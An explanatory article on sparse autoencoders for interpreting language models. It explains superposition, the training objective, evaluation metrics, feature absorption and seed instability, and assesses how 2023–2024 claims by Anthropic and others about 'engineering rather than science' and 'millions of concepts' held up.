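# Public claims about sparse autoencoders in 2024 and how they held up

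## How sparse autoencoders work and what their scores measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can understand. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Writers often call language models black boxes because people can see their inputs and outputs but not the reasons for a particular output. Between October 2023 and late 2024, the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published SAE results on their own language models. Companies, journalists, online commentators and at least one investor drew larger conclusions from these results: that researchers had mapped millions of concepts, that only engineering work remained, that the black box was open. Whether those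 conclusions were fair depends largely on what an SAE does and what its scores measure.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or a fragment of one), every layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Researchers usually can't interpret such a layer by checking what kind of text makes each neuron's output large, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to only one concept monosemantic.

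One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. (A direction is a pattern of raised and lowered activations across many neurons, in fixed proportions.) A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. But as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons if the angles can be slightly off. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, every concept with an overlapping direction looks faintly present too. This interference does little harm if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly all text, because two overlapping concepts then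 rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in tiny networks that they trained to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. This shows that superposition can happen, but it is much harder to tell whether it happens in language models and how much of their polysemanticity comes from it. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

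Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain this with an example in which one on-off neuron has to help predict the next token in four mutually exclusive situations, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron switches on for only one situation, the average loss (the penalty for poor predictions that training reduces) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it switches on for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues gave up on designing a language model to be readable from the start and instead tried to decode an ordinary one after training.

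### From activations to features and back

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a form of dictionary learning, a family of techniques that rewrite data as a sum of a few items from a large learned set. In an SAE, the items are called features, and each feature i has a direction dᵢ in the space of activations.

Take one list of activations, x. The encoder computes, for every feature, the dot product of x with a learned vector wᵢ (roughly, how far x points along wᵢ) and adds a learned constant bᵢ. An operation called ReLU then turns any negative result into zero:

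fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The result fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this token, and zero means that the feature is off. The decoder goes the other way. It adds up the directions, each in its measured amount, together with a constant b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The sum x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The number of features n is normally much larger than the number of neurons; Bricken and colleagues concentrated on 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons and went as high as 131,072. Training then adjusts all the vectors and constants, over billions of examples, to make this quantity small:

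loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 sparsity penalty, with a weight λ that the researcher picks. Without a penalty, an SAE with more features than neurons could copy its input perfectly in endless ways, nearly all of them useless to a reader. The penalty increases the loss in proportion to feature strength, so training favors descriptions that use few features at a time. Researchers don't supply a list of concepts. After training, people or another language model look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and try to name what those texts have in common.

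The laboratories varied this method. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) used the same vectors for encoding and decoding, so that wᵢ = dᵢ. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) multiplied each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training can reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. The L1 term also causes shrinkage, which lowers the strength of every feature, including those that belong in the reconstruction. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k strongest features on each token, a rule called TopK. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) gave each feature its own threshold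 and set anything below it to zero.

Researchers use the word "feature" both for the units that an SAE learns and for the concepts that the language model supposedly works with, which causes some confusion. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units "latents" to keep the two apart. Training an SAE always produces these units, whether or not they match anything in the language model's own computation.

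### What the scores count

The usual measure of reconstruction is variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that does no better than always answering with the average gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The figure means little without the number of active features per token, since a looser limit on that number generally makes reconstruction easier. The size of the dictionary needs a correction as well, because some features never switch on. Templeton and colleagues count a feature as dead if it is inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, so an SAE with a million features, half of them dead, really has half a million.

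Another score measures how much worse the language model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. On this test, the 4,096 features of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to the predictions, where deleting the layer's output counts as 0%. Gao and colleagues objected to using deletion as the baseline for larger models because deleting the main stream of activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

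These scores measure how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's activations and how few features it uses. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues called the loss "only a proxy" for interpretability, and Lieberum and colleagues reported that the field had no consensus on how to measure quality reliably.

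### An example in two dimensions

It is easy to see the problem with a layer of two neurons and three concepts, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same triangle in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, with red, green and blue as the concepts. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with either of the others. Suppose, in the SAE's favor, that training has already found exactly these three directions, that the encoder uses them too, as in Cunningham and colleagues' design, and that the constants are zero.

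| Activation | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Feature strengths after ReLU | 1 − squared error ÷ squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₂ | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | 100% |
| 2d₁ + 1d₂ | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 75% |
| 1d₁ + 1d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 75% |

When only one concept is present, the SAE works because interference produces two negative numbers, which ReLU removes. With two units of d₁ and one of d₂, the overlap cancels d₂ entirely. The SAE returns 1.5 of d₁, so it misses one concept and understates the other. The activation has a squared length of 3 and the squared error is 0.75, so the reconstruction score is still 75%. In the last row, the SAE identifies both concepts at half strength and gets the same score, so a good reconstruction score does not show that the SAE found the right features.

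Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that if at most two of the three concepts are present, the two neuron values determine the amounts uniquely, so "two of d₁ and one of d₂" is the only right answer. But no choice of encoder vectors and constants can recover the right amounts in every such mixture. To read off d₁ correctly each time, the vector w₁ would need a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with both d₂ and d₃. This is impossible because the three directions add up to zero, so their dot products with any vector must also add up to zero. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves more generally that an encoder with one linear step and one simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse mixture, even where a slower search could. The penalty can also give a wrong answer the lower loss. In the second row, the correct answer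 has a loss of 3λ and the wrong one has a loss of 0.75 + 1.5λ, so the wrong answer's loss is lower for any λ above 0.5.

Bricken and colleagues preferred a weak encoder because a more powerful one might find features that the language model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as the model's own layers. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related point, that a stored concept is useful only to the extent that its value can be recovered despite interference. O'Neill and colleagues respond with an experiment on GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, in which more complex encoders produced more interpretable features. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the features that are easier for people to name aren't necessarily the ones the model uses.

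### Does this happen at a realistic size?

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions rather than two, so directions can overlap far less. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% in an easier test where every direction was equally common. The failure therefore depends on the SAE's design and the data, and variance explained did not distinguish the three SAEs that failed from the one that did better.

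Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues ran a control experiment. They compared normal SAEs with SAEs trained with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. The restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the normal ones, and scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated interpretability test. One version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room for real learning, so the results don't show that random features do as well as learned ones. But the gaps are worryingly small for scores that people use as evidence of learning.

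High variance explained can also have little to do with concepts. In many language models, a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE can get most of the score just by reproducing that direction. In an extreme case, Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs trained on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Google DeepMind's later Gemma Scope 2 release, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about twice the overall share. In other published SAEs, rescaling the activations before training reduces the distortion.

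Better reconstruction can even come with worse features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with infinitely many features, one active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate feature for every possible activation, but would reveal no structure. In a milder, practical case, the test suite *SAEBench* (2025) found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features in a hierarchy, reconstruct slightly less well than rival designs but are much better at separating concepts.

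### Three claims that are easy to run together

When a laboratory announces that it has found a feature for some concept inside a language model, a reader may take this to mean that some features are interpretable, that the features fully and correctly describe the model, or that they are useful for some task. Public statements often merged these claims, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

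There is good evidence that interpretable features exist. Bricken and colleagues examined one that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A very similar feature also appeared in a second model, trained separately. Bricken and colleagues hand-picked their examples for being easy to analyse, so the examples may not be typical, but that hardly weakens the evidence that some interpretable features exist.

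It is much harder to show that an SAE's features give a full and correct account of a model. Bricken and colleagues wrote that how much of the layer their features captured was the question they were "least able to answer", and they took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The set of features also changes with the size of the dictionary. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64 (a way of writing data as text), while an SAE with 4,096 had three. The set can also change when researchers repeat the training. In the five models most affected by a dominant direction, Delisle and Tan found that an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features, depending on the model, had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. In an August 2024 essay, *the strong feature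 hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, a co-author of *Gemma Scope*, thought there was considerable evidence that many concepts have directions, but that finding more of these directions did little to show that a model consists only of them.

Usefulness is a separate claim from completeness, and testing it requires a comparison with the simpler method that would otherwise do the job, such as a linear probe (a basic classifier trained on labelled activations). A dictionary that misses most of a model might still contain the one feature a safety team needs, and a complete one might be slower and less accurate than the probe.

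### The main releases

- **September 2023:** Cunningham and colleagues train SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.
- **4 October 2023:** Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity*, on a language model with a single layer.
- **21 May 2024:** Anthropic publishes *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.
- **June 2024:** OpenAI publishes *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which includes an SAE for GPT-4.
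- **31 July 2024:** Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope, more than 400 free SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

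## The claim that only engineering stood between researchers and understanding

Superposition was the main reason to doubt that anyone could ever interpret the internal activity of a large language model, and in 2022 it was unclear whether any method could separate the overlapping directions. In autumn 2023, two groups reported that SAEs could. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that their work "indicates that it is possible to resolve superposition in language models", using a method that scales and needs no labelled data.

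Anthropic went further in its October 2023 post about *Towards Monosemanticity*, saying it now felt, for the first time, that the next big obstacle to understanding large language models was "engineering rather than science". Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research, wrote in a thread on 5 October that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem". In May 2024, when Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet, Olah told the New York Times that what "seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Bricken and colleagues also wrote in the 2023 paper itself that much of the field's agenda would now depend on a "difficult engineering and scaling problem", the kind AI companies are good at.

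In an engineering problem, people know what they want and can tell when they have it, but still need to build it bigger, faster or cheaper. A problem is scientific if they don't know whether the thing they want exists, or have no way to recognize it. If only engineering was missing, the defects of SAEs should shrink as people train larger ones on more data with better settings, which gives a rough test of the claim.

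A narrow version of the claim was soon confirmed. In 2023, researchers worried that SAEs might not work on commercial models at all, but eight months later Templeton and colleagues had extracted many interpretable features from one. The wider version, that extracting features at scale would amount to understanding the model, has held up much less well.

### What the papers warned of

The evidence behind the October 2023 statement came from a model with one layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because each feature affects the output almost linearly, which makes the effect easy to calculate. They noted that the same property might make their results less likely to hold in deeper models, though Cunningham and colleagues' work on models with several layers reassured them. Anthropic's researchers later considered the spread of a concept over several layers one of the most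 serious problems, and a one-layer model could not reveal it.

Bricken and colleagues described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent, because they had no systematic way to tell good features from bad ones. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of true features, but elsewhere allowed that there might be no correct number of features. They hoped this wouldn't matter much, since a dictionary of the wrong size might "fail gracefully" and show the same structure at a coarser or finer resolution.

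Cunningham and colleagues also found reasons for caution. When they replaced the activations of one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (A perplexity of 40 means the next token is about as uncertain as a random pick from 40 equally likely ones.) In early layers, their features were far easier to interpret than the alternatives, but the advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last layer. They also varied the sparsity penalty and looked for a kink in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, which would have suggested a natural number of parts. The curve was smooth, which they took as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

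The 2024 paper is even harder to reconcile with the public claim. Templeton and colleagues distinguish superficial limitations from "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research to address", and novel research is closer to science than to engineering. One difficulty was that they had no ground truth to optimize, so they could study precisely how to lower the training loss without knowing whether a lower loss gave them what they wanted. They once tried a different sparsity penalty that improved the scores but made the features less interpretable, and they couldn't explain why.

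Another difficulty was cross-layer superposition. Training doesn't reward a model for computing something in one layer rather than another, so the model may spread a single concept over several layers, and an SAE trained on one layer then captures only part of it. Templeton and colleagues partly avoided this by working on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. But the total at the middle of the model includes only what the earlier layers have added. The team called the issue "very fundamental" and did not know how to solve it.

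Even a perfect set of features would have left two further obstacles. Concepts may also be spread across attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, and SAEs on the residual stream do not resolve this. And because feature directions overlap, some connections between features are accidental. These connections, called interference weights, make it hard to see which features actually affect which others. Templeton and colleagues also thought that they had found only a small part of the model's features, and that finding the rest with current methods would take more computing power than training the model had.

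Olah's remark to the New York Times is compatible with this list, since it concerned one fear and didn't rule out others. But Anthropic's 2023 sentence conflicts with the list because it ranked engineering above every scientific obstacle to interpreting large models. The paper had already raised some of those obstacles, and experiments soon measured them.

### Features that stay silent when they should respond

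An SAE feature can seem to represent one clear concept and still miss some obvious examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced this to the sparsity penalty, which causes it when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both the word and its first letter will have both directions present whenever it reads "short".

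Call the two directions p, for "starts with S", and c, for "short". Suppose that they have length 1, lie at right angles and appear with strength 1. The natural dictionary has one feature for p and one for c. A second dictionary keeps p but replaces c with a blend of the two, (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but they pay different sparsity penalties:

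| Concepts present | Natural dictionary: strengths | Penalty | Blended dictionary: strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" only | 1, 0 | λ | 1, 0 | λ |
| "starts with S" and "short" | 1, 1 | 2λ | 0, √2 | 1.41λ |

Training therefore pushes the autoencoder toward the blended dictionary, in which the "starts with S" feature turns off for "short". This is called feature absorption because the feature for "short" has absorbed the general concept.

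Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect with artificial data. They trained an SAE with four features on four concepts, whose directions were at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one concept, present 5% of the time, occurred only together with another, present 25% of the time, the SAE learned the blend. At those rates, blending lowers the average sparsity penalty for the pair from 0.30λ to about 0.27λ, so training favored the wrong answer even though the experiment contained no superposition and the dictionary was the right size.

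To study real models, Chanin and colleagues chose a concept with known correct answers, the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes on the activations of Gemma 2 2B to detect each letter and compared them with the SAE features that matched each letter best. In one Gemma Scope SAE, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right when it responds with how many true cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the token "short". Feature 1085, which represents the word "short", activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's as feature 6510's was, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off made the model worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of it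 that pointed along the probe. This showed that the model was getting the letter from the "short" feature.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones, and no Gemma Scope SAE matched the probes. Changing the settings mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Features in sparser SAEs raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases. Absorption was also more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The measured rates are probably underestimates, because a case counts only if the main features are completely off and one other feature clearly takes over.

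Bricken and colleagues had seen mild versions of this. Their Arabic-script feature failed to respond to the prefix meaning "the" in five examples, and a second Arabic feature responded in those five. In 2023 this looked like two similar features covering different cases. Chanin and colleagues showed that the training objective rewards such gaps wherever concepts form a hierarchy, as human concepts often do.

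Better designs may still fix absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) both use the first-letter test to judge new kinds of SAE. If one of them succeeds, it will be by changing the method's assumptions about how concepts are related, which more computing power would not have done.

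### No fixed list of parts

The claim that only engineering remains depends on there being a definite set of features to extract. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs were converging on such a set. The paper defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that don't break down further.

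"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether SAE dictionaries are complete by training eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If adding it made the reconstruction worse, the feature duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. The paper reports many features of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were missing information as well as describing some of it more coarsely. An optimist could take this as a reason to train larger SAEs.

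The larger dictionaries had a different problem, however, because they could combine separate concepts into one feature. If a model represents three colors and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square", while a larger one can learn all nine combinations and use just one. The sparsity penalty favors the nine, even though they add no information and hide that color and shape are separate. To see whether this happened in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and the parts resembled features from smaller SAEs.

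A meta-SAE has all the weaknesses of an SAE, so this doesn't prove that GPT-2 itself represents Einstein as a combination of those parts. It does show that large dictionaries fail by the method's own standard, because an SAE can break their features into simpler ones. It also weakens the hope that SAEs fail gracefully. Anthropic had described dictionary size as a "knob" for the resolution at which researchers see the model. Higher resolution shouldn't merge separate features, but Bricken and colleagues had noticed that features sometimes merge as well as split when the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist, but conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to find them.

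Uniqueness fares no better. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random numbers from which training started. They then paired up the features of the two SAEs so as to make the average similarity as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner by its encoder vector and by its decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

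Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M in separate runs, shared 42% of their features. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, only 30% matched. Each run missed readable features that another run found. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a clear and accurate description, but its assigned partner in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words.

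The overlap varied between SAEs. It increased with longer training, and SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, which Anthropic used in both of its papers, were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features matched. But the overlap fell as the dictionary grew, and Paulo and Belrose concluded that "SAEs seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". If a large enough SAE could find a definite list of features, one would expect the overlap to rise with size.

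Anthropic's post had said that features were largely universal between models, but much of the apparent contradiction comes from how similarity was measured. Bricken and colleagues took each feature of one model and looked for the feature of a second model that responded to the most similar text. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. This test lets several features share the same match and doesn't require their directions to be similar. It is good evidence that SAEs find similar kinds of features in similar models, but it doesn't show that they find the same set.

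### Random networks and random features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the SAEs had no learned concepts to find. Yet automated interpretability scores were much the same for random models as for trained ones, as were the usual measures of SAE quality. To produce the interpretability scores, a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature responds. Some readers compared the result to a famous brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of activity in a dead salmon.

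Defenders of SAEs replied that researchers had run this kind of control since the first Anthropic paper. Bricken and colleagues had shuffled the weights of their trained model, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or mathematical typesetting, and the researchers could not interpret them. Single-token features are also the easiest for an automated test, because a simple description like "responds to the word *file*" predicts their behavior almost perfectly, so a random model can get high scores from trivial features.

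This reply is a convincing defense of the features, but making it means conceding that the score is unreliable. Bricken and colleagues had named automated interpretability as a strong contender for solving the problem of recognizing good features, and the 2024 paper relied on automated ratings more heavily than the first. If the score can't separate a trained network from a random one, people still have to inspect the features, and nobody can inspect millions of them.

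Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 by randomizing the SAE and leaving the language model unchanged. Their tests on artificial data had already shown that the reconstruction score is a poor measure of how many true directions an SAE recovers. With about 71% of the variance explained, TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three designs only 7–9%. In the easier version, TopK recovered nearly all of the true directions, while BatchTopK, a closely related design, recovered 3 of 3,200.

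The gap between designs is the best evidence in this experiment for the engineering view, since a modest change in method produced a very large improvement. But Korznikov and colleagues could see the improvement only because they had made the data themselves and knew the right answers. On a real language model, researchers have only the reconstruction score, which would have made the four designs look equally good, and engineers can't steadily improve a method without a measure that detects the improvement.

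The experiments on real models support the same conclusion. One test transfers feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. SAEs whose directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.73 on this test, against 0.72 for normal SAEs. On a test of finding a single feature that detects a given concept, the constrained SAEs scored 0.69, against 0.72 for normal ones. With tens of thousands of features available, some will match almost any concept by chance.

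Learned directions still performed better than random ones. When the researchers fixed the directions completely at random, the variance explained fell from 85% to 58% in one design, and scores on the editing test fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That is fair, but the lack of a trustworthy measure was one of the scientific problems that Anthropic's researchers listed in 2023.

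### Changing the method to follow concepts across layers

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) concludes that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvements before many of the hoped-for benefits can arrive. Its authors came from across the field and included Joshua Batson of Anthropic, who had also worked on *Towards Monosemanticity*.

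Anthropic's own work changed direction too. In March 2025 its researchers published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which set out to show how features combine into an answer, and which dealt with cross-layer superposition by replacing the SAE with something different. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations. The new tool, a cross-layer transcoder, takes in the activations that enter a layer and predicts what the model's neuron layers will put out. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one, with a separate direction for each:

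output of layer L ≈ sum of fᵢ dᵢ,L over all features i that read from layer L or an earlier layer

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ,L is the direction it contributes to layer L. If a model builds up the same concept over layers 5, 6 and 7, three separate SAEs might each learn a separate feature for it, and a researcher would have to work out that the three belong together. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the concept with one feature that reads from layer 5 and writes to all three layers.

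The researchers then replaced the model's neurons with these features and studied one prompt at a time. They kept the attention patterns (which tokens the model draws information from) fixed from the original run and added back whatever the features failed to predict, so that the substitute gave exactly the original output. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication, so the researchers could draw a graph of which features influenced which, remove the unimportant ones, and test what remained by changing features in the original model.

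In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This improves on a list of features because it identifies an intermediate step that the model never wrote down and confirms it by experiment.

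The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the accounts themselves, so the figure isn't an estimate of the success rate in ordinary use. They also say that even the successful accounts capture only a small part of what the model was doing. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens, which leaves attention superposition unsolved. Parts of the model's activity that the features fail to predict remain in the graph as unexplained contributions.

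Some of this progress was engineering, since training features that span a whole commercial model takes a lot of computing. But scaling up the 2023 method would not have produced the improvement on cross-layer superposition, which came from a new idea of what a feature is.

### What imperfect features can still tell

The best defense of SAEs is that their features can be useful even if they don't form a complete and correct list. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing an SAE's output as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of many ways to divide them into categories. Leask and colleagues likewise suggest trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic were already close to this position in 2024, when they called features and superposition "a pragmatically useful theory" that was still not well tested.

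Later work on random seeds strengthens this defense. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared runs across many models and SAE designs and found that the features that reappeared from run to run contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. They weren't arbitrary as a group, however, because different runs produced different directions within the same small region of the activation space. On this account, much of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose measured comes from differences in how runs divide up a region they have in common.

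This result may not hold for every model. Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, in the five models most affected by a dominant direction, the most important features were less likely than randomly picked ones to reappear in a second run. Where the result does hold, someone who wants a rough idea of what a model represents can still learn a good deal from an SAE, even if another training run would not reproduce it exactly.

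When a well-tested feature activates strongly, that is usually good evidence that the concept is present, even if the feature is imperfect. Researchers can check this by changing the feature and watching the output. An inactive feature is much weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because another feature may have absorbed the concept, or the SAE may not have learned a feature for it in that training run. SAEs are therefore better for discovering that a model represents something than for showing that it doesn't.

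## The claim that millions of concepts had been mapped

On 21 May 2024, Anthropic announced its results on Claude 3 Sonnet in a post titled *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. The company said it had "identified how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude Sonnet" and called this the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern production model. The claim to be first is plausible, since earlier SAE work had used much smaller models and OpenAI published its GPT-4 results 16 days later. The number is harder to judge because Anthropic counted features, which are not the same as concepts, and neither count measures how much of the model is still unmapped.

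### How many features there were

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on residual stream activations from halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as 35% was unexplained even at the one layer the team studied.

Many of the features were also dead (inactive over 10 million tokens). Templeton and colleagues give the dead share for each SAE, and multiplying the rest by the SAE's size gives the number of live features:

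| SAE | Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |
| All three | 38,797,312 | about 60% | 15.5 million |

Templeton and colleagues give a live count only for the largest SAE, about 12 million. The other live counts and the bottom row are calculated from rounded percentages. The total also counts many things more than once, because the three SAEs were trained on the same activations and will find much of the same structure. For example, a San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The best single figure for what Anthropic found is probably the 12 million.

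"Millions" is therefore an accurate count of features, but higher figures also circulated. In a July essay in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah put the number of features in one SAE, presumably the largest, at 13 million. Adding the live features of the other two gives about 17 million, which may be the source of the public figure of 17 million. If so, that figure counts overlapping features separately. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, a recruitment post from later in 2024, gives the number as "tens of millions". That is correct only if it includes the dead features, which were more than half of the 39 million.

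The count of dead features may be too high, because a feature for something very rare can look dead. If a feature switches on once in 20 million tokens on average, a random sample of 10 million tokens will miss it about 61% of the time. Some of the 22 million dead features in the largest SAE may have been working. But OpenAI used the same test on an SAE with 16 million features and found only 7% dead, which suggests that most of Anthropic's dead features were failures of training. Templeton and colleagues also expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

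### Whether each feature is a concept

Nobody could inspect 12 million features, so Templeton and colleagues took random samples. They examined 50 features and 50 neurons by hand and ran an automated comparison of 100 of each. The features were clearly easier to interpret. For 82% of the features tested in the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so most of these features did not simply duplicate a neuron. This is good evidence that a typical feature is easier to interpret than a typical neuron, but it doesn't show how many of the 12 million match a concept that a person would recognize.

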